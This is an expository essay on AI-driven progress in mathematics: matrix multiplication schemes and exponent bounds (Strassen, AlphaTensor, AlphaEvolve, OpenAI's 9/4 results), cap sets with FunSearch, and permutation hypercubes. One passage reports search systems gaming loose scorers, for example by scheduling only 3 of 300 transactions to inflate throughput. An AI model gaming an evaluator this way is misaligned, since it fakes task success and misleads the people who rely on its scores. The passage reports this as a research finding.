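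VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, but it is the kind of intermediate step whose absence Aaronson had treated as a warning sign. His 2010 list included a weaker statement about permanents and determinants among the results a real proof should produce along the way. The algebraic setting may also be easier in one respect, because researchers have less evidence there for the pseudorandom functions on which the natural proofs barrier depends. Success with VP and VNP therefore doesn't show that AI can get past that barrier for ordinary circuits.

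A day later OpenAI claimed a lower bound on how fast any algorithm can multiply large matrices. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He now felt for the first time "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far", a line Basu and Sabin quote. His surprise matters because he had spent years explaining why such proofs were out of reach. In June, before these results, the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) had argued that AI was already providing most of the practical benefits people expected from P = NP, by finding good solutions to many hard problems, while codes remained unbroken. Success on the problems people meet in practice is compatible with P ≠ NP, which only requires every fast algorithm to fail on some inputs.

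## Faster matrix multiplication

It is easier to make progress on matrix multiplication than on P versus NP. A single method with fewer steps counts as progress, and a computer can check it exactly, whereas a proof about P versus NP has to cover every possible method. Some researchers look for efficient schemes for small matrices, such as 4 × 4. Others study how fast the number of steps must grow as matrices become very large. AI systems have set records in both areas since 2022, but only the work on small matrices is a direct search for methods that someone could run.

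### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Suppose one matrix has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has the rows (e, f) and (g, h). The school method combines every row of the first with every column of the second, so their product has the rows

(ae + bg, af + bh) and
(ce + dg, cf + dh).

The standard method takes 8 multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. For two n × n matrices it takes n³, because the answer has n² entries and each is a sum of n products.

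In 1969 Volker Strassen published a scheme for 2 × 2 matrices that needs only 7:

m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
m₂ = (c + d)e
m₃ = a(f − h)
m₄ = d(g − e)
m₅ = (a + b)h
m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The first row of the answer is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅. The second row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. The top-right entry should be af + bh, and m₃ + m₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

Saving one multiplication is worth 14 extra additions when a, b and the other entries are themselves matrices, though it seems not to be for single numbers. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, and Strassen's formulas work on blocks because they never rely on ae being equal to ea, which is usually false for matrices. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices therefore takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Repeating this k times handles matrices with n = 2ᵏ rows using 7ᵏ multiplications. Since 7ᵏ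 equals n^(log₂ 7), the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.807 instead of n³, and the number of additions grows at the same rate.

For n = 1,024, the scheme uses 282 million multiplications, against 1.07 billion for the school method. With additions included, it uses 1.97 billion operations against 2.15 billion, only about 8 per cent fewer. Real programs do better by switching to the school method once the blocks are small.

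According to the mathematician Joseph Landsberg, Strassen found the scheme while trying to prove by elimination that none existed. In 1971 Shmuel Winograd proved that 6 multiplications are not enough.

### Schemes as tables of numbers

Searching for schemes by computer requires describing them as numbers. Take a table with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry of the first matrix, an entry of the second and an entry of the answer. A cell contains 1 if the answer's entry includes the product of the other two entries, and 0 otherwise. For example, the cell for a, f and the top-right entry contains 1 because that entry is af + bh. Eight cells contain 1.

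Each multiplication in a scheme produces a table of the same shape. Strassen adds m₃ = a(f − h) to the top-right and bottom-right entries, so m₃ puts 1 in the cells for af in those two entries and −1 in the cells for ah. Of these four values, only the 1 for af in the top right belongs in the target table, and the tables of m₅, m₆ and m₁ cancel the other three. A scheme is correct exactly when its tables add up to the target table. Mathematicians call a three-way table a tensor, and its rank is the smallest number of single-multiplication tables that add up to it.

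This gives search a clear target. Three lists of weights describe each multiplication: one for the first matrix, one for the second and one for the answer. In the 4 × 4 case each list has 16 numbers, so a scheme with 48 multiplications consists of 2,304 numbers that must satisfy 4,096 equations. A computer can check all the equations almost instantly. It can also score a wrong scheme by adding up the squared errors across the equations. This score changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it to reduce the error, whereas on a large parity problem the gradient provides almost no guidance.

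However, a low error does not guarantee that an exact scheme is nearby. For example, calculating both a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ exactly takes three multiplications, but two can approximate them as closely as desired. The approximate scheme computes a₀b₀ and (a₀ + λa₁)(b₀ + λb₁), subtracts the first from the second and divides by a small number λ. With a₀ = 2, a₁ = 3, b₀ = 5, b₁ = 7 and λ = 0.001, this gives 29.021 for the sum instead of 29. A smaller λ reduces the error but increases the weight 1/λ, so a search that only follows the error can increase its weights without limit and never reach an exact scheme.

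In 2013 Alexey Smirnov dealt with this by limiting the size of the weights and gradually rounding them while a program reduced the error. He found a way to multiply a 3 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 6 one with 40 multiplications instead of 54. Combining this scheme with its versions in the other two orientations gives a way to multiply 54 × 54 matrices with 40³ = 64,000 multiplications, so the work grows as n^2.774, more slowly than with Strassen's method. Smirnov achieved this by numerical search years before researchers applied neural networks to the problem.

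### AlphaTensor and the random walkers

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search into a game for a system called AlphaTensor. The game starts with the target table, and each move subtracts the table of one multiplication. The player tries to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. With weights from −2 to 2, the 4 × 4 game has around 10³³ possible moves at every turn. A neural network learned from its own games which moves were promising, and a tree search explored them.

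Google DeepMind (2022), which built AlphaTensor, reports that the system started without any known multiplication schemes and rediscovered Strassen's. But its designers gave it a network suited to the structure of the problem and a way to exploit the problem's symmetries. They also generated practice puzzles with known answers by choosing some multiplications at random and adding up their tables.

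The best-known result was a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 using 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for applying Strassen's scheme twice. The new scheme depends on 1 + 1 = 0, so it gives wrong answers for ordinary numbers.

Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced AlphaTensor's number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95. They also said they had matched its 4 × 4 result without a neural network. *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, quotes them acknowledging that their 5 × 5 scheme started from AlphaTensor's.

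Their method is a random walk through correct schemes. If two multiplications have weight lists (u, v, w) and (u, v′, w′), sharing the first list, then replacing them with (u, v + v′, w) and (u, v′, w′ − w) leaves the sum of their tables unchanged. The walk makes such swaps at random. Occasionally two multiplications end up with two lists in common and can be merged into one. This is close to blind trial and error, but the algebra ensures that every step lands on a correct scheme. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the walk to schemes with certain symmetries and cut the 5 × 5 record for ordinary numbers from 97 multiplications to 93.

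### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described a more general Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A person first supplies instructions for the task, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). AlphaEvolve then picks earlier programs from its database and uses language models to change them. It runs and scores the new versions and adds the best correct ones to the database, while preserving some variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too soon. Researchers have since used it on many other mathematical problems.

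For matrix multiplication, the evolving program searched for multiplication schemes by gradient descent. The starting version, written by humans, already did this in a standard way. Each version began with random weights, reduced the error in the table and rounded the weights to exact values. The evaluator scored each version by how few multiplications its schemes needed. The language models gradually changed the starting weights, the error measure and how the program took its steps.

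Trial and error therefore happened at three levels. Gradient descent had trained the language models, selection improved the programs they wrote, and every program used gradient descent to adjust the weights of a scheme. In the terms used here, a trained solver improved a direct search.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. The most famous improvement multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The claim in news reports that this was the first advance on Strassen's 49 in 56 years is true only with qualifications. AlphaTensor had already reached 47 modulo 2, and in 1970 Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 for numbers that can be halved and for which ab = ba. Unlike AlphaEvolve's scheme, Waksman's method can't be applied to blocks, so its saving doesn't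 build up as matrices grow.

The original scheme used complex weights even for real matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed them with a suitable change of coordinates in the matrices, which turns one correct scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. Multiplying certain rows and columns by the imaginary unit i was enough to remove the complex weights from a related AlphaEvolve scheme for 3 × 4 and 4 × 7 matrices. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) shows that no such change of coordinates can turn the 4 × 4 scheme into one with only whole-number weights. It also examines a different 48-multiplication scheme from which no such change can remove the complex weights.

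By late 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* had reduced the work beyond the 48 multiplications to 204 additions and scalings. Applied recursively to n × n matrices, this version needs about 7.375 × n^2.792 operations, compared with about 6 × n^2.807 for a well-known variant of Strassen's scheme with 15 additions. If both recurse down to single numbers, the new scheme needs fewer operations only once the matrices have about a million rows.

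Even for 3 × 3 matrices, the minimum number of multiplications is unknown. In 1976 Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23, and nobody has found one with 22. To beat Strassen's rate of growth, a 3 × 3 scheme would have to use 21 or fewer. *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026), done with the AI system Claude and checked in Lean, reduced the number of additions but still used 23 multiplications.

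### The exponent for very large matrices

The other line of research concerns ω (omega), the smallest exponent for which two large n × n matrices can be multiplied with work that grows as n^ω, allowing for an arbitrarily small addition to the exponent. ω cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Strassen's scheme shows that ω is at most 2.807.

Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, divides the history into inventing frameworks for bounding ω and finding examples that do well within them. The first new framework came from approximate schemes like the one above that replaced three multiplications with two. These schemes had trapped numerical searches and are useless as exact answers, but around 1980 Dario Bini showed that they can be converted into exact algorithms without raising the exponent.

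Arnold Schönhage then proved that an efficient way to do several unrelated matrix multiplications together also gives an upper bound on ω. In his example, multiplying a column of 4 numbers by a row of 4 takes 16 multiplications, and multiplying a row of 9 by a column of 9 takes 9. An approximate algorithm that does both together takes 17 instead of 25. His theorem then gives 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, so ω is at most about 2.548. He later refined this to 2.522.

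Strassen's laser method, from the 1980s, can start from matrix multiplications that overlap. One example is calculating x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for every i from 1 to q, given the numbers x₀, …, x_q and y₀, …, y_q. The approximate trick needs q + 1 multiplications instead of 2q, because all the sums can share x₀y₀. The terms x₀yᵢ form one small matrix multiplication and the terms xᵢy₀ form another, but both contribute to the same outputs. Combining many copies of the calculation produces large matrix multiplications that overlap in the same way. The laser method multiplies the variables by carefully chosen powers of λ. As λ goes to zero, most of these large multiplications disappear, and those that remain have no variables in common.

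Combining n copies in each of three orientations takes (q + 1)³ⁿ multiplications. The calculation contains 8ⁿ blocks, each as much work as multiplying two qⁿ × qⁿ matrices, and roughly 4ⁿ of them remain. Schönhage's theorem then yields 4q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³. Setting q = 5 gives 5^ω ≤ 54, so ω is at most 2.479.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd adapted the method to a better starting calculation and by 1990 had reached an exponent of 2.376. For more than three decades afterwards, every improvement came from analysing larger and larger combinations of copies of that calculation. Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved in 2015 that a broad version of this approach cannot get below 2.3078. Like the barriers for P versus NP, the theorem showed researchers which kind of attempt could not succeed.

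### Gradient descent inside a human framework

Later calculations with the laser method require many decisions about what share of each type of block to keep. Alman, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication*, reached an upper bound on ω of 2.371339 by no longer treating two of the three dimensions alike. They also proved that any choice of shares that meets a list of conditions gives a valid upper bound, so a computer can search for the best choice without risk of producing a false theorem.

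Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent for this search in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They reorganised the calculation to run in parallel, which let them go one level deeper and raised the number of adjustable quantities from about 25,000 to 7 million. Gradient descent alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimisation program, testing each version for around five hours, and brought the total reduction to 0.000162. The researchers rounded the result to fractions and checked every condition exactly, establishing a new bound of 2.371177.

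Dupont and colleagues wrote that larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas. An AI system had found such an idea by October, when *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent by another 0.000018.

### From 2.371 to 2.25

OpenAI released three proofs from an internal model in the autumn of 2026. The first barely improved on the laser method, the second reached 2.258 in September, and the third reached 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Li traces the improvement to a way of avoiding the waste in Strassen's laser method, which discards most of the blocks because they overlap. If one could instead join them into a single larger matrix multiplication, 2^ω could replace the factor 4 in the inequality. The case q = 3 would then give 6^ω ≤ 64 and a bound of 2.322, lower than any the laser method had achieved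 in decades.

The blocks don't fit together because the same position in the shared outputs acts as a row number in one block and a column number in another. OpenAI's proof keeps them separate by combining the whole calculation with a polynomial multiplication, so that each block's output becomes the coefficient of a different power of t. For m blocks, the polynomial multiplication takes 2m ordinary multiplications, so the method uses 2m copies of the whole calculation to produce m of the larger matrix multiplications. This is twice the ideal number of copies, but the factor of 2 stops mattering in large enough combinations.

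Starting from polynomials instead of Strassen's calculation lowers the bound further. Multiplying two quadratics by the school method takes 9 multiplications, but evaluating both at five points, multiplying the values at each point and reconstructing the product takes only 5. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) shows how such savings lead to a bound of 9/4.

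By the three tests used here, the proof contains structural insight. Li condenses the key step into a short lemma that applies to other tensors. Amanov and colleagues extend the result from complex numbers to every field (every number system with the four arithmetic operations). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) does the same. The same ideas show that an n² × n matrix can be multiplied by an n × n² matrix in barely more than n⁴ steps, which is about the number of entries in the answer. Amanov and colleagues also prove that no combination of the approach's current ingredients gives a bound below 9/4.

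Most of the ideas behind the result were already known, but no one had combined them. Li describes the central argument as an asymmetric use of Strassen's method, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) identifies a 2026 paper by Josh Alman and Li as an uncited template.

A reader can't tell from a finished proof how many ideas the model tried first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that each solution took three hours of computation on average. The successes are therefore a selection from many attempts, which is also a kind of trial and error, although the model had already learned a great deal of mathematics.

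On 24 November OpenAI went further and claimed that ω is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the argument, which starts from a network that sorts a list and looks for repeated items. If ω were below 9/4, one could keep compressing many such networks into one until it was smaller than the task allows. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, and three proof checkers accepted it for algorithms without division, but by 26 November no outside mathematicians had published an assessment. In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed that ω is 2, as many researchers had hoped. The two claims can't both be right, and the Lean check is a good reason to favour OpenAI's.

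### Two records that measure different things

AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices correspond to an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792. That would have been the lowest known upper bound on ω in 1978, but a lower one was found in 1979.

| Year | Result | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.795 |
| 1979 | Bini and others | 2.780 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
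| 1980s | Strassen's laser method | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

The 4 × 4 scheme still has the advantage that anyone can write it down and run it. The algorithms behind the lower exponents beat Strassen's only on matrices that Quanta Magazine (2022) calls "absurdly large". OpenAI's first proof of 9/4 did not construct an algorithm and, as *What the Machine Invented* notes, gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since supplied a constructive proof, but a construction can still be far too large to use.

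The claimed lower limit is equally uninformative about small matrices. OpenAI's paper derives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, rounded up, for n × n matrices, though OpenAI has not formalised this result in Lean. For 4 × 4 matrices the minimum is 12, far below 48.

### How much people supplied in advance

The searches for small schemes owe much of their success to Strassen. He showed that a scheme for small matrices can also multiply large ones if it works on blocks, which reduced a question about matrices of every size to a finite list of equations. Vassilevska Williams, who worked on several of the records for ω, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that it is hard to think of the best algorithm for a 100 × 100 matrix, but a fast one for small matrices can be reused on large ones. AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve and the random walks all started from this reduction.

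The searches contributed the weights, which no one had managed to work out by reasoning. A 48-multiplication scheme passes the test of carrying over, since it works on blocks of any size. It does poorly on the other two tests because its 2,304 numbers don't show why 48 multiplications are enough or whether 47 would be.

Dupont and colleagues depended even more on existing theory. Without the laser method and the theorem of Alman and colleagues, their 7 million numbers would have had no connection to matrix multiplication. Refinements of that framework lowered the bound on ω by less than 0.005 between 1990 and August 2026, while changing the framework lowered it by 0.12 within weeks. This history supports Ngo's view that big advances need a new idea, and Dupont and colleagues were right to expect one, but it doesn't support the further assumption that a person has to come up with it.

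## Cap sets and the search for extreme examples

The cap set problem is to find how many points a set can contain if no three of them lie on a line. As with a multiplication scheme, a computer can quickly check any example. In 2023, a search that used a language model found a larger set in eight dimensions than any known before. The best upper limit on the size of such sets came from a short algebraic argument in 2016, which produced no examples.

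### Points with no three in a line

A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their numbers in every position add up to zero modulo 3, which happens exactly when those numbers are all equal or all different. Lines can wrap around the edge of the grid, so (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) form a line in two dimensions.

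In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set of four. None of them contains a 2, so no three have all different numbers in any position, and three different points can't agree in every position.

Five points are too many for a cap set in this grid. Four lines pass through each point of the set, and each of those lines can contain at most one other point of the set. With five points, each of the four lines would have to contain exactly one of the other four points, so every line in the grid would contain either two points of the set or none. But three parallel lines cover the whole grid, so the set would have an even number of points, not five.

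The points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set of size 2ⁿ in n dimensions, but larger ones exist. In six dimensions, the largest has 112 points, compared with 64 from this construction. Nobody knows the maximum beyond six dimensions. Joining the coordinates of every point in one cap set to those of every point in another gives a cap set whose size is the product of the two. Combining k copies of the 112-point set this way gives 112ᵏ points in 6k dimensions, so the maximum grows at least as fast as about 2.195ⁿ.

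### How FunSearch works

In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and around 3^1,600 sets to consider. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, looks for a short program that builds a good set. People write the fixed part of the program, which repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. Only the function that assigns the priorities changes, and at first it gives every point the same one. The search then repeats four steps:

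1. The system picks two stored programs, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them into a prompt in order of score.
2. A language model trained on computer code writes a new version. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid output.
4. The system stores the remaining programs with their scores, so that they can appear in later prompts.

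The programs evolve in separate groups called islands. Periodically, the system clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with one of the best programs from the surviving islands. The system generated about a million programs to reach the published results.

The fixed part never completes a line, so every priority function that runs properly produces a valid cap set and gets a graded score. This makes the feedback much more useful, because a partly good function can score better than a bad one, which isn't true of a partly right guess at a large parity.

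FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record of 496 relied on a complicated combination of smaller cap sets, and nobody had given FunSearch any way of combining them. But this result doesn't improve the growth rate, because the eighth root of 512 is 2.181, less than the 2.195 from six dimensions.

To improve the growth rate, the researchers searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into enormous ones. FunSearch, again using a priority function, built a recipe with 12 positions that raised the best rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

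The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the positions within any group left the recipe unchanged. So they searched only among recipes with such symmetries, where choosing one list of numbers also fixes many others. This made larger recipes practical and raised the rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The improvement is modest. Even in 1,000 dimensions, it makes the set only about 2.7 times as large.

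People learned less from the 512-point set. The program that built it ranked points by whether the same number appears at mirrored positions, counting from the front and from the back. From this rule, the researchers could write down the set by hand, and they noticed similarities to the 112-point set. But in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) describe the set as larger than any found before and say they still have no satisfying explanation for its size, and that there may not be one. Ellenberg had worked on FunSearch.

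### The limit from polynomials

Ellenberg had also helped to prove the upper limit. *On large subsets of F_q^n with no three-term arithmetic progression* (Ellenberg and Gijswijt, 2016) showed that cap sets can't grow faster than about 2.756ⁿ. Nobody had previously proved a limit of the form cⁿ with c below 3, as *Proof of a Conjecture of Kleinberg-Sawin-Speyer* (Pebody, 2016) notes. The key idea came from Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, who had used it weeks earlier for a similar problem modulo 4. Terence Tao's version of the argument is the easiest to follow.

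Any cap set A defines a three-way table with one cell for every choice of x, y and z from A. A cell contains 1 if x + y + z = 0 modulo 3 in every position, and 0 otherwise. Three different points never add to zero, because A contains no line. Two equal points and a different one never do either, since x + x + z = 0 modulo 3 means that z = x. The 1s therefore appear only on the diagonal, where x = y = z.

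There is also a formula for this table. Modulo 3, the expression 1 − s² equals 1 when s is 0, and equals 0 when s is 1 or 2. Each cell is therefore the product, over all n positions, of

1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)².

Multiplying this out gives terms that are each a product of a part in x, a part in y and a part in z. The degrees of the three parts add up to at most 2n, so at least one part has degree at most 2n/3. Let N be the number of possible low-degree parts in one point. Grouping terms that share such a part turns the whole table into a sum of at most 3N pieces, each a function of one point times a function of the other two.

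A diagonal table with |A| ones needs at least |A| such pieces. Suppose k of the pieces separate out x. One can add up the table's layers for different x, using weights that make those k pieces cancel while at least |A| − k of the weights are nonzero. The sum is an ordinary two-way diagonal table with at least |A| − k nonzero entries. Each remaining piece is now a function of y times a function of z, and by linear algebra the table needs at least |A| − k of them. So A has at most 3N points.

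The last step is to count. Each low-degree part multiplies powers of the n coordinates, with every exponent 0, 1 or 2. In eight dimensions, 927 of the 6,561 combinations have a degree of at most 5, so no cap set has more than 2,781 points. In general, a combination of degree d contributes tᵈ when one multiplies out (1 + t + t²)ⁿ. For t between 0 and 1, every low-degree combination contributes at least t^(2n/3), so

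N ≤ ((1 + t + t²)/t^(2/3))ⁿ.

The best choice is t ≈ 0.593, which gives about 2.7551ⁿ.

No collection of cap sets could have established this, just as no number of failed formulas could prove that the general quintic can't be solved in radicals. A cap set of 512 points shows only that the maximum in eight dimensions is at least 512. In principle, a computer could settle one dimension by checking every set, but the theorem covers infinitely many dimensions. The proof assumes only that A contains no line, so it also applies to sets that nobody has constructed.

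The true growth rate is between 2.2202 and 2.7551, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that mathematicians have no consensus on where. Pebody's result explains why the polynomial proof alone can't lower the upper limit, which is the kind of failure that structural insight should predict. The proof also applies, without change, to lists of triples in which the x of one triple, the y of a second and the z of a third add up to zero only when all three come from the same triple. Pebody proved a conjecture which implies that such lists exist at almost the maximum size the proof allows. A proof of a lower upper limit for cap sets must therefore use the fact that x, y and z come from one set.

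### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

The cap set problem is only one problem, and it suits this kind of search well. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

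For most problems, the evolving programs were themselves search methods, each with a fixed time in which to find a good example. In a harder mode, a program had to give a construction for every size, and the evaluator scored it on many sizes at once. One success in this mode concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction and should be as small as possible. With three coordinates modulo a prime p, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

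p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 13 this is 697 of the 2,197 points. The two main terms match earlier work, so only the small last term is new. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved the formula and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

People contributed more to the work on Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set contains, for every point in the space, all the other points of some line through that point. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse with Deep Think. The mathematicians used simpler surfaces and a probabilistic argument instead, and obtained a smaller set than any previously known.

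A hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on a two-dimensional version of the problem. In a number system with q elements, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q of the q² points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched it. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions.

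The form of the score mattered too. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, counting the touching cylinders was a poor guide. A score based on the distances between cylinders improved gradually as they moved closer together, and using it made the search faster and more successful.

AlphaEvolve also exploited loose scorers. If a function must be positive everywhere but the verifier checks it only at certain points, a program can score well with a function that dips below zero between them. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) describe a more blatant case in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. Several search systems had to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The top program got five times the baseline score by scheduling only 3 of them. Selection then spread the trick, and in the worst run the 69 best distinct programs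 all used it. A cap set scorer is harder to exploit this way, because a computer can check every line exactly.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to assemble. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The results fit this description, though nobody can reliably sort problems into these two groups beforehand. Georgiev and colleagues suggest using AlphaEvolve's failures as a measure of how hard a problem is.

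### The language model or the search

Systems like FunSearch combine a language model with rules for choosing which earlier programs to include in its prompt. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how much these rules matter. They compared 30 fixed search strategies on three problems with four language models, generating more than 3.1 million programs in total. The baseline strategy always asked the model to modify the best program so far. For a given model and problem, every strategy could generate the same number of programs.

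None of the 30 strategies reliably beat the baseline. The best one picked a random earlier program 20 per cent of the time and otherwise used the current best. Its advantage had a p-value of 0.023 when tested alone, but a result like this is unsurprising among 30 strategies, and the corrected value was 0.678. The most elaborate strategies, which copied OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, ranked last.

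Changing the language model had a much larger effect on some problems. The Heilbronn triangle problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. With the baseline strategy, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 24.5 per cent and one with 20 billion scored 91.3 per cent, although the larger model generated only a fifth as many programs. But on a problem about inequalities, all four models scored between 94 and 97 per cent.

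Oved and colleagues removed the evolution. They had a model write thousands of programs independently from the task description and kept the best. Each evolved program takes about six times as much computation as an independent one, because its prompt has to include earlier programs. When they matched total computation and excluded programs that exploited the scorer, evolution was ahead by at most 5 per cent in 12 of 15 comparisons. It was ahead by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where improving a good program keeps producing gains for a long time. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while independent sampling had mostly levelled off, so a longer test might favour evolution more.

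These results suggest that success on many tasks depends mostly on how well the model writes plausible programs and how well the evaluator picks out the best. The person who defines the task also matters. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple and complex methods did about equally well on mathematical bounds when they had the same search space, and that enlarging the search space improved all of them.

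There is some evidence on the other side. *LEVI* (2026) argues that a better search design can make up for a smaller language model. Gupta and colleagues report that LEVI needs far fewer attempts than OpenEvolve, but OpenEvolve ranked poorly, so that is a weak standard. They also raised the average score from 84.35 per cent for the baseline to 85.75 per cent, at the same cost, by starting 12 runs with various strategies and dropping the weakest at three checkpoints.

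Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) went further in *AgentDiscover* by letting the language model plan the search. The model selects which earlier attempts to examine, runs experiments and changes strategy when progress stalls. They report better scores at lower cost than systems with fixed strategies. They present this as an application of Sutton's argument, since a search strategy that people choose in advance is also built-in human knowledge.

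### A pattern in permutations

Ellenberg and colleagues used both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve on a problem about permutations, the possible orders of n numbers. One permutation is lower than another if the first can be turned into the second by swaps that each increase the number of pairs in the wrong order. Two permutations and everything between them form an interval. The problem is to find how large an interval can be if it has the structure of a hypercube, meaning that independent yes-or-no choices determine its members.

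With the numbers 0 to 3, the interval from 0213 to 3120 is such a hypercube. Four questions identify each of its members:

- Are the first two numbers in increasing order?
- Are the last two numbers in increasing order?
- Does 0 come before 1?
- Does 2 come before 3?

Answering yes to all four gives 0213, and answering no to all four gives 3120. Every other combination of answers also gives exactly one permutation, so the interval has 2⁴ = 16 members and dimension 4.

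The researchers scored pairs of permutations by a quantity that is quick to calculate and equals the dimension whenever the interval is a hypercube. They had reached 2n − 4 by hand for even n and wanted to know whether this was the maximum. FunSearch soon found programs that did about as well. They then ran AlphaEvolve, averaging the score over all n from 10 to 50 and asking for a general construction. For several hours it found only programs whose results grew in proportion to n, but by the next morning it had one whose results grew faster. The run tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs and used about $70 of language model output.

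Williamson (2026), one of the researchers, recounts in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that people took several days to work out what the program did. Most of the code did nothing useful. When n is a power of 2, the part that mattered writes each position in binary and reverses the digits. For n = 8, position 1 is 001 in binary, which becomes 100, or 4. Doing this for positions 0 to 7 gives the permutation 04261537, and the other end of the interval is the same list backwards.

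Ellenberg and colleagues proved that this gives a hypercube for every power of 2. If n = 2ᵐ, the hypercube has dimension m × 2ᵐ⁻¹. For n = 32 this is 80, compared with 60 from the earlier construction. A hypercube of dimension d has 2ᵈ members and there are fewer than nⁿ permutations, so the largest possible dimension is less than twice this. They also found a simple description of every permutation in the interval, which mathematicians already knew from work on numerical integration. By October 2026, *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* had given a new proof and used the result in geometry.

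This is a clearer case of structural insight than the 512-point cap set, because the rule is short and works for sizes far beyond those in the search. AlphaEvolve produced the pattern, and people recognised it and proved that it continues. The researchers had the pair of permutations for n = 8 before they used AlphaEvolve, but they noticed the binary rule only when a program produced the same kind of permutation at many sizes.

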